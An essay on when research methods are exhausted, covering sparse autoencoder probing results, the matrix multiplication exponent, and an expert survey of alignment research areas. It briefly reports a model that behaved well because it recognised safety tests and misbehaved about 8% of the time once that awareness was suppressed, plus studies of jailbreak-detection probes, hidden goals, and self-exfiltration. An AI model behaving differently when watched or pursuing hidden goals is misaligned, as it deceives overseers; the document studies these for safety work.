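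They then tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, this researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the probes slightly lowered average performance. This can happen when a method does best on the validation set partly by luck.

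Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. They also changed the test prompts on eight datasets, for instance by translating them. When data was scarce or unbalanced, the researcher would have chosen SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but average performance would not have improved. Wrong labels and altered prompts made the validation set unreliable for choosing a probe, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

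The team also tried using SAEs to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that they were repeatedly misled by promising results, and that the SAEs' advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare against. Baseline audits of optimisers found the same thing.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, using 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak. They then tested the probes on another 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included two new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous text in capital letters.

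An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe has an advantage on familiar data because it learns from labelled examples of the exact concept, whereas the SAE's training doesn't involve the concept. The result on unfamiliar prompts is harder to excuse, because Smith and colleagues expected a few clean features to help there. They also found that a linear probe did worse on the SAE's approximation x̂ than on the original activations, so the SAE seems to have lost some of the information the probe needed.

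One detail slightly favours SAEs. The team had used them to discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They fixed this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from their earlier work with SAEs. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into it. Their own experiment alone wouldn't have persuaded them, but other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge and at steering a model's behaviour, and the clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods.

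### Scores that partly random features can match

If SAEs do badly on practical tasks, their good scores on the usual tests need an explanation. Korznikov and colleagues first tested four SAE designs on artificial data, where they knew which features the SAEs should find. They invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 of them into each list of 100 numbers, and checked whether the SAEs could recover them. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in that data, which looks respectable, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

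An SAE can do this by learning the common features. Under the formula Korznikov and colleagues used to set the frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all appearances. Missing the rare ones therefore adds little approximation error, but a rare concept could be the one a safety researcher wants to find.

Results on artificial data also depend on the settings. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them while the other three recovered almost none. The artificial activations were built as sums of a few separate features, so the experiment tests how well SAEs work if the superposition hypothesis is true.

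The next experiment used real language models. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the features. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the encoder's weights or the decoder's features at random values. In a third version, they let the features move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They trained everything else as usual.

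| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To compute the interpretability score, a language model describes a feature based on text that activates it. The description is good if a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Features that were mostly random passed this test almost as often as trained ones.

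The partly random features in the third version could still learn a fair amount. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) free to change. Korznikov and colleagues chose this version because they had noticed that ordinary training also leaves features near where they began. Their results are stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs. If a nearly random feature and a trained one get similar scores, a slightly better score is weak evidence that a new design has come closer to the network's real concepts.

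*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examines six quality measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Chanin thinks two of them should be dropped. One of these is supposed to measure how well researchers can remove a bias from a classifier by switching off the features responsible. At some settings, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

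Chanin also scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to measure noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then two single scores have to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is statistically reliable. This comes to 0.016 for interpretability, 0.012 for probing with five features and 0.035 for probing with one. These thresholds come from a different SAE, but they suggest that the 0.03 lead of trained SAEs on interpretability is real, if small. The same lead in probing could be noise if the probe uses only one feature.

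Most published improvements involve similar designs, so Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured approximation error. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best in each of the three training runs. Apart from the measures of approximation error, the most reliable was the probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, whereas SAEBench's original probing test used five datasets.

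Much of the work on SAE designs was therefore misdirected. Researchers were reducing approximation error, which was easy to measure, and choosing between designs with tests that often couldn't distinguish them. Smith and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future work focus on the method's limitations instead.

### Where sparse autoencoders help

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 138 studies and gave a more favourable picture. It distinguishes four possible claims about features: that they match the true structure, that people can describe them accurately, that the network uses them, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, editing a feature can change an answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. By this standard, Golden Gate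 Claude demonstrated control over a model, which is weaker than an explanation of how it works.

Some studies find that SAE features beat raw activations at classifying text. The advantage shrinks when the probe on raw activations can use every word of the input rather than only the last one. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't say that this explains the whole disagreement, because the studies differ in too many ways.

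The negative results have similar problems. On a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple edit to the raw activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent edit to SAE features scored 42.3. But the two edits were made in different layers, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the SAE. Prompt wording can also matter as much as the method. In one study of sentiment classification, an SAE-based technique gained 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another.

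The best case for using SAEs is to explore a model without a specific question in mind. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, lists several discoveries that researchers made with them: that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, that a model plans ahead, and, in one exercise, that a model had a hidden goal other researchers had trained into it. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses about unexplained behaviour, but that they lose to simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

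Lamsiyah and colleagues give much the same advice. A researcher with a known target should start with a well-tuned probe, trained on as many labels as the SAE would get. An SAE is more attractive for someone who will reuse one set of features across many questions. The 113 datasets all had known targets, so the comparison tested SAEs where probes are strongest. Discovery is harder to score. The discoveries so far are individual successes, and researchers have rarely counted how often the method finds nothing or misleads them.

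### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its opinion of SAEs and had also stopped aiming for a nearly complete explanation of how networks work. It chose instead to solve practical safety problems with whatever methods worked best. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could make activations readable. It now wants researchers to check their progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tasks they can score today that stand in for a longer-term goal.

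In the team's main example, which comes from Anthropic, SAEs did no better than a very simple edit to the model's activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in safety tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

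Google DeepMind cites several obstacles to complete explanations. SAEs still make substantial approximation errors, with no sign that these will go away. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the first part was doing. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single pass through the network covers only a fraction of what they do. The team doesn't rule out achieving complete explanations, but considers that goal one bet among several. Its change of direction is only weak evidence against the goal, because the team also particularly values work that could be useful within two to five years, in case much more powerful AI arrives that soon.

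In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good at producing insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore chose problems that don't need completeness. If a model adds a security hole to important code, for example, researchers could investigate whether it was confused or acting deliberately. They would need evidence about one incident, not proof that the model never deceives anyone.

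One critic replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the consequences of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that if interpretability work has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that wins on the task will survive, and researchers may stop trying to understand the model.

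This warning is fair for tasks where a crude method wins without much understanding. But proxy tasks can also test understanding directly, as the hidden-goal exercise did. Without such tasks, several groups spent a long time improving SAE scores before anyone learned how the method compared with a linear probe.

### The claim that neurons were readable all along

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped make the case for polysemantic neurons and superposition, but he now argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. If he is right, the problem SAEs were meant to solve mostly didn't exist.

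His best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He thinks it detects the V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Other mixtures come from what Cammarata calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. In an extract printed in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

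In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, and expects the work to get easier over time because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

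In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an attempt to have GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Most explanations scored poorly, and press reports put the share of readable neurons at 1.7%. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. The different standards create more uncertainty than the sampling does, since the 2023 project scored automatic explanations, whereas the new estimate counts neurons with one main meaning. As thezvi points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison.

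Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment, while thezvi quotes an observer who found interpretability researchers much less impressed. Dean Ball was enthusiastic but warned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata could be wrong about the finding or about what it means. Nanda thought the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that describing neurons one at a time can give a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different in combination with another.

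Nanda's last point is about superposition. Even if every neuron has one main meaning, a concept could still be spread over many neurons, and a researcher would have to know the combination to find it. Other evidence supports part of Cammarata's case. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that seemingly unrelated concepts interfere with each other in similar ways across different models. Edits based on patterns shared by two small models also changed the behaviour of larger ones, which would be surprising if concepts were mixed purely at random. But shared patterns could also arise if different networks use superposition in similar ways.

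A clever observer can find a common theme in almost any group of pictures, so the V-shape explanation needs to predict the neuron's responses to new ones. The foxes, pool tables and snail shells are the right kind of evidence if someone chose them before seeing how the neuron responded. The audit also needs the control that Korznikov and colleagues applied to SAEs. If the same observers found "one main job" in 85% of randomly chosen mixtures of neurons, 90% for real neurons would be unimpressive. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is due.

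### Other directions after sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in ordinary text. The Google DeepMind team is particularly keen on this as a way to automate interpretability.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is skeptical of tools of this kind because nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Such errors are hard to detect, since a false description can still be plausible.

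Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire also describe moving away from SAEs, in Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. They now study geometric structure in a model's activations. So at least two leading groups have shifted their attention away from SAEs, but they disagree about what should replace them.

### What would decide between the explanations

SAEs look nearly exhausted as a method for detecting and controlling known concepts. Two teams tested them under favourable conditions, and simpler methods still performed better. Later designs have improved mainly on scores that Korznikov and Chanin found inadequate. A new design that beat a well-tuned probe across the 113 datasets, using the same labels, would overturn this judgement.

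If Cammarata is right, the problem was wrongly posed and researchers should return to individual neurons. Critics of practical work instead see complete explanation as a core difficulty that Google DeepMind's team has set aside. The two views imply different answers to how well people can predict a model's behaviour from its internals.

A blind contest could test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against other methods. One group would train several hidden behaviours into a model. Other teams, with equal time and computing power, would look for those behaviours using neurons, SAEs, practical tools such as probes and translation into text, or only the model's answers. Each team would write down in advance how the model would act in new situations, and judges would count both the team's correct predictions and the behaviours it missed.

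A clear win for the neuron team would support Cammarata's view that the building blocks were readable from the start, while a win for the practical tools would support Google DeepMind's choice. If every team found the obvious behaviours and missed the rest, completeness would still be unsolved, but that would show that more people should work on it only if the neuron team also missed fewer behaviours as it explained more of the network, as we'd expect if Cammarata is right that understanding compounds. If explaining twice as many neurons left just as many behaviours undiscovered, moving researchers back to complete explanation would probably gain little for now.

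## Matrix multiplication: an exhausted method and an unfinished problem

Interpretability researchers can't prove that sparse autoencoders have reached their limit, because they have no exact definition of success. Researchers who study how fast a computer can multiply matrices have an exact goal, which is to find a single number called ω (omega). In 2014, three of them proved a barrier result for the method behind every recent improvement. In October and November 2026, an AI model at OpenAI found a much better method and then proved that no method can improve on it. We can therefore compare what the evidence suggested before October with the true answer.

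### The exponent ω

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of the first by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. For 2-by-2 matrices X and Y, the top-right entry of the product XY is x₁₁y₁₂ + x₁₂y₂₂.

The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the textbook method uses n multiplications for each, so it takes n³ multiplications in total. Any method needs at least about n² operations, because it has to produce n² numbers. The exponent ω is the smallest number such that, for any ε above zero, n^(ω+ε) operations are enough when n is large. So ω lies between 2 and 3.

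For a long time people assumed it was 3. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that 2-by-2 matrices need eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven. He first added or subtracted some of the entries, so that one multiplication could contribute to several parts of the answer. For example, he computed the top-right entry as

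x₁₁(y₁₂ − y₂₂) + (x₁₁ + x₁₂)y₂₂ = x₁₁y₁₂ + x₁₂y₂₂

This still takes two multiplications, but the second product, (x₁₁ + x₁₂)y₂₂, also helps to give the top-left entry.

The formula also works when the entries are matrices, so one can split each large matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks using seven multiplications, and treat each of those smaller multiplications in the same way. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten rounds of splitting reduce the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million). For n-by-n matrices, the number is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. The extra additions don't affect the exponent.

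A formula like Strassen's is called an *identity*. If an identity does the work of V ordinary multiplications in a matrix product with only r, then

ω ≤ 3 log r / log V

For Strassen's identity, V = 8 and r = 7, which gives log₂ 7 again.

### The laser method

In 1987, Strassen introduced the *laser method*, which makes use of cheap identities whose parts overlap. His example has two lists of numbers, x₀ to x_q and y₀ to y_q, and the aim is to compute x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for every i from 1 to q. Done directly, this takes 2q multiplications. But for any small number λ,

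[(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) − x₀y₀] / λ = x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ + λxᵢyᵢ

The left side needs q + 1 multiplications, one for each i and one for x₀y₀, which is the same for every i. The error λxᵢyᵢ vanishes as λ approaches zero, and a standard technique removes it without changing the exponent.

Those 2q multiplications don't form a matrix product, because the index i acts as a column number in x₀yᵢ but as a row number in xᵢy₀, and both terms contribute to the same output. If they did form one, the formula above with q = 3 would give ω < 2.322.

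The laser method combines the identity with itself many times, then sets some of the variables to zero until the remaining matrix products no longer overlap. This loses part of the saving. Strassen obtained a bound of 2.479 this way. Coppersmith and Winograd applied a stronger version of the method to a richer identity and reached 2.3872. They then squared that identity (combined it with itself once) before applying the method, which gave 2.3755 in 1990. Squaring helps because some of the overlapping products merge into larger ones and don't have to be thrown away.

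Later researchers mostly repeated this with higher powers of the same identity.

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Reduction since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.3755 | – |
| 2010 | 2.3730 | 0.0025 |
| 2012 | 2.3728642 | 0.0001 |
| 2014 | 2.3728639 | 0.0000003 |
| 2021 | 2.3728596 | 0.0000043 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.0015 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.1212 |

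From 1990 to August 2026 the bound fell by about 0.004. François Le Gall, who set the 2014 record, called the improvements since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain" in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024).

### What the 2014 barrier covered

In the year he set his record, Le Gall also helped to prove two limits on further gains (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014, *Fast Matrix Multiplication*). The first applies to the method researchers had been using, which was to square the Coppersmith–Winograd identity repeatedly and analyse each power in the same way. No number of squarings could bring the exponent down to 2.3725. The record was already 2.3729, so this method could lower it by less than 0.0004.

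The other limit, 2.3078, covers a much larger family of methods, which can use any power of the identity and many other ways of merging the overlapping products. The proof counts the products that don't overlap. These must use different groups of variables, so there can't be more of them than there are groups, and merging can add only a limited amount.

Later researchers lowered the bound below 2.3725 by changing the analysis. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the refinement behind the best bounds since 2022 "combination loss analysis". It recovers some of the savings that the older calculations lost between one level of squaring and the next. The gains from 2021 to 2025 were about 350 times as large as those from 2014 to 2021, though the bound never came close to 2.3078. Shrinking gains were therefore an unreliable guide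 to how much improvement remained, even within one method.

### The upper bound of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released three papers by an internal AI model on the exponent ω. The first improved the record only slightly, using another elaborate refinement of the laser method. The second lowered the bound to 2.258, and the third, dated 2 October, proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Together they lowered the bound by about 0.121, roughly 28 times as much as researchers had in the previous 36 years.

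Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, attributes the advance to a step called *untwisting*, which solves the problem of the index that acts as both a row and a column number. Suppose q matrix products of the same shape share their outputs, but with conflicting numberings. Untwisting turns 2q copies of this bundle into q copies of one larger matrix product that contains all the pieces. It does this by running the bundle alongside a polynomial multiplication that takes little computation and keeps the pieces apart.

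This loses a factor of 2, but the loss becomes negligible if one first combines the bundle with itself r times. The total loss is still a factor of 2, so the loss per copy is 2^(1/r), which approaches 1 as r grows. With untwisting, Strassen's 1987 identity gives the bound of 2.322 that he couldn't reach, and this alone beats every record up to August 2026.

To get from there to 9/4, the model replaced Strassen's identity with the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each normally takes *a*² multiplications, but 2*a* − 1 are enough if you evaluate both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the values at each point, and find the polynomial that fits the results.

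The remaining question is how much matrix multiplication one can extract from this. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a short version of the argument. Let P(a, b) be the amount, measured in the same way as V above, that one can extract from multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b. Untwisting makes it possible to add up the amounts from overlapping pieces, which leads to two rules:

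- 2P(a, b) ≥ P(a, b − 1) + P(a, b + 1), so each extra coefficient adds no more than the one before it.
- P(a, 4a − 1) ≥ 3P(a, a), because the longer multiplication contains three shorter ones.

By the second rule, lengthening one polynomial from a to 4a − 1 coefficients adds at least 2P(a, a), in fewer than 3a steps. By the first rule, the earliest steps add the most, so a single extra coefficient at length a raises P by a fraction of at least about 2/(3a). Lengthening the other polynomial does the same. Each time a grows by 1, P(a, a) therefore grows by a fraction of about 4/(3a), which means that it grows at least as fast as a^(4/3). Putting r = 2a − 1 and V = a^(4/3) into the formula for ω gives

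ω ≤ 3 log(2a − 1) / (4/3 × log a)

and the right side approaches 9/4 as a grows.

OpenAI's proof showed that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit one. Its basic step obtains c + 2 polynomial products, one of them only in part, from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. For each choice of c, repeating the step gives any exponent above

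(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, already better than the August record, and about 2.261 for c = 100. The algorithm is useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous. Several other groups re-proved the bound within weeks, and Doğan and colleagues checked their version in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

Li confirms that the new argument doesn't fit the framework of the 2014 proof. The numbers alone don't establish this, even though 9/4 is less than 2.3078. The Coppersmith–Winograd identity comes in different sizes, and 2.3078 is the limit for the size that the record-holders used. For the smallest size, which OpenAI's model used to reach 2.258, Ambainis and colleagues could rule out only bounds below 2.2387, and 9/4 is above that.

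### The lower bound of November 2026

On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof by an internal model that ω is also at least 9/4, so it is exactly 9/4. The proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, not counting additions. This bound is weak for small matrices, giving only 3 for 2-by-2 matrices, which need 7. But it grows at the right rate, and ω depends only on that rate.

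Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof works by contradiction. It starts with a network that checks a list for repeated items by sorting it and comparing neighbours. If ω were below 9/4, one could use the identities for fast multiplication to compress many such networks, each checking its own list, into one smaller network. Repeating the compression would eventually produce a network smaller than the minimum that the paper proves for the same task. OpenAI also verified the value of the exponent in Lean.

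That minimum is a separate discovery, which two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. It implies that a circuit of simple logic gates needs at least n(log n)^a gates to check a list of n items for repeats, where a is a positive constant. For general circuits, earlier minimums for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. Williams describes such problems as "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks this result may be more important than the one about matrices. Researchers had lacked a technique, though half a century with almost no progress had looked much like saturation.

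### What the evidence showed before and after

Before October 2026, the shrinking gains could plausibly have meant either that ω was only slightly below 2.37 and the problem was almost finished, or that the laser method was running out. The 2014 barrier didn't rule out the first explanation, because it put no lower limit on ω. But it showed that repeated squaring would have stalled near 2.3725 whatever the value of ω. The stall was therefore evidence about the method, and almost no evidence of how much the bound on ω could still be improved.

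The barrier allowed larger improvements for the wider family of methods. A perfect version of the laser method might have lowered the August record to 2.3078, a gain about 15 times as large as that of the previous 36 years, though Ambainis and colleagues suspected that the method's true limit was higher than 2.3078. The case for calling the laser method exhausted therefore rested on both the barrier and decades of tiny gains, and neither would have been enough alone.

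It is harder to say that the effort was misdirected. In hindsight, a researcher who found untwisting would have achieved far more than one who analysed another power of the Coppersmith–Winograd identity. The proof relies on old ingredients, the laser method and a cancellation rule that Strassen published in 1988. But researchers had also tried different approaches, such as one based on the symmetries of groups, and some of those ran into barriers too. Nobody knew which other direction would succeed, so moving people away from the laser method might not have helped much.

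A second barrier followed soon after the October proof. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) showed that no combination of that proof's ingredients could give a bound below 9/4. This closely resembled 2014, when a successful method had a known limit and ω might have been lower. This time ω turned out to equal the method's limit. A barrier result can't distinguish these cases, because it covers only the methods in its definition. Only the November lower bound, which covers every method, showed that the question was finished.

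The lack of a known barrier would have been equally misleading. Li examined the identities for multiplying polynomials and knew of no barrier to using them to prove that ω = 2, but we now know that such a proof is impossible.

Many experts had expected ω to be 2. Ambainis and colleagues described this as a common conjecture in 2014, and in September 2026 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed to have proved it. According to Kasanmascheff, the value 9/4 surprised Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation, less than the prospect of any proof that ω is greater than 2. Before Strassen, people had assumed that ω was 3, so experts had guessed first too high and then too low.

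The mistake affected their estimate of how much was left to gain. In 2014 the record was 2.3729. If ω had been 2, methods within the 2.3078 limit could have achieved at most 17% of the remaining reduction. Since ω is actually 9/4, those methods could have achieved up to 53%. The practical advice was still the same, because the experts who thought progress would need a new method were right. This is a reason to treat specialists' views on what a method can do separately from their views on what the final answer will be, even when both are collected in the same survey.

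The question of the exponent is now saturated in the strict sense, because no further effort can lower it. Related questions are still open. The new lower bound covers only square matrices. For an n-by-n^k matrix multiplied by an n^k-by-n one, Amanov and colleagues show that the exponent is 2 for k up to 1/2. For larger k they give an upper bound of 1 + k + 1/(4k), which the November result shows is exact at k = 1. The best methods for matrices of practical size are also unknown. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that searches for algorithms, cut the number of multiplications needed for two 4-by-4 complex matrices from Strassen's 49 to 48.

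### Why most subfields have no such proofs

A barrier result needs an exact goal and an exact description of a family of methods. Researchers on ω had both, because they agreed on what counts as an operation and almost all their records came from variations on one identity. Jailbreak researchers, by contrast, have no formal definition of harmful output, and "sparse autoencoders" is a loose label for designs that people keep changing. Even for ω, a modest change to the analysis got below the 2.3725 limit. In a subfield where methods have no fixed form, researchers would learn little about the next version of a method from a proof about the current one.

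Matching bounds are rarer still, because a lower bound has to hold even for methods that nobody has invented. Generations of researchers have lowered the upper bound on ω, but nobody has proved that ω is greater than 2, even though few problems are more clearly defined. In most AI subfields, researchers can only estimate limits from experiments, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for adversarial training.

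## Asking experts which difficulties in AI alignment are neglected

Alignment researchers have no exact goal like ω and no benchmark for whether an AI system far more capable than people would do what people intend. Anyone who wants to know whether the field neglects its core difficulty therefore has to rely largely on specialists' judgement. The specialists need to say how much a difficulty matters, how many people already work on it and whether more would help. The most detailed survey so far covered importance and likely progress but not existing work, which other researchers have tried to count.

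### The 2025 survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They drew up the list mainly from a 2024 literature review and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, starting with the first authors of papers chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area, a response rate of about 10%.

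Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise. For each area in a category, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- *Importance*: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
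- *Tractability*: about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to significant and measurable progress on the area's challenges.

The team averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score,

promise = importance × tractability

with a maximum of 25. The winner was research on predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Next came tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, tests for deception and scheming, and the monitoring of AI agents. General theory of how neural networks learn ended up near the bottom.

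All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. This is only weak evidence against saturation, because few people would say in a survey meant to guide funders that their own field needs no money.

### Important areas where progress looks hard

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues also looked for areas that scored much higher on importance than on tractability. Their summary mentions eight such areas, but their table has nine rows. The extra one is probably the last row, because it fits neither of the two groups in the summary (security engineering and a deeper understanding of models).

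| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Protecting model parameters from theft | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Running models in isolated, encrypted environments | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
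| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

A neglected core difficulty would score high on importance but lower on tractability, because a modest grant probably wouldn't produce visible results within two years. That gives researchers and funders a reason to choose other problems. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on, fits this description well.

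Other kinds of problem produce the same pattern. Protecting a model's parameters from theft may need mostly money and organisation, and O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for such security work. Eliciting latent knowledge may need an idea that nobody has had. The tractability score can't distinguish a problem that is expensive to solve from one that nobody knows how to start. It also doesn't measure neglect, because the team didn't ask how much work each area already gets.

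The summary describes these areas as "not tractable", which is too strong for some of them. The eight people who rated eliciting latent knowledge gave it an average score of 3.25, where 3 is neutral, so they leaned slightly towards expecting progress. The average for all the areas in the ranking was only a little higher, at about 3.5.

The promise score tends to rank such areas low. Eliciting latent knowledge comes 39th out of 76, behind work on measuring models' uncertainty, which scored 3.75 on both questions. A five-point scale also represents long shots poorly. Suppose that solving a core difficulty would be worth 1,000 units and that $10 million would raise the chance of solving it by one percentage point, for an expected gain of 10 units. A safer project is worth 20 units, and the same money would raise its chance of success by 40 percentage points, for an expected gain of 8. An honest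 respondent might give the core difficulty 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and the safer project 4 for both. The promise scores would then be 10 and 16, which ranks the worse investment first.

### Few raters, who mostly judged their own areas

The highest scores come from very few people. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it 5. If a fourth person had answered "neutral", its importance score would have dropped to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.13, moving it from first to joint fourth.

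On average, about five people rated each area. The team left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Leaving out areas with so few ratings is statistically sensible, but it may remove the most neglected ones, because a difficulty that hardly anyone works on has hardly any specialists to rate it.

Inviting people to rate the areas they know best makes the answers better informed, but it also means they are judging the value of their own work. The team hoped the resulting bias would be similar across areas, so that it would raise all the scores without changing their order much. They couldn't check this because the responses were anonymous. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list.

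### Counting research agendas

Another approach is to count the work on each problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of public papers and posts into about 70 *agendas*, which are bodies of work with similar methods or aims, or the same leaders. It links each agenda to one or more of 13 alignment problems, adapted from a 2023 list by a researcher known as davidad. The totals below come from the review's *Orthodox Problems* page. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than people.

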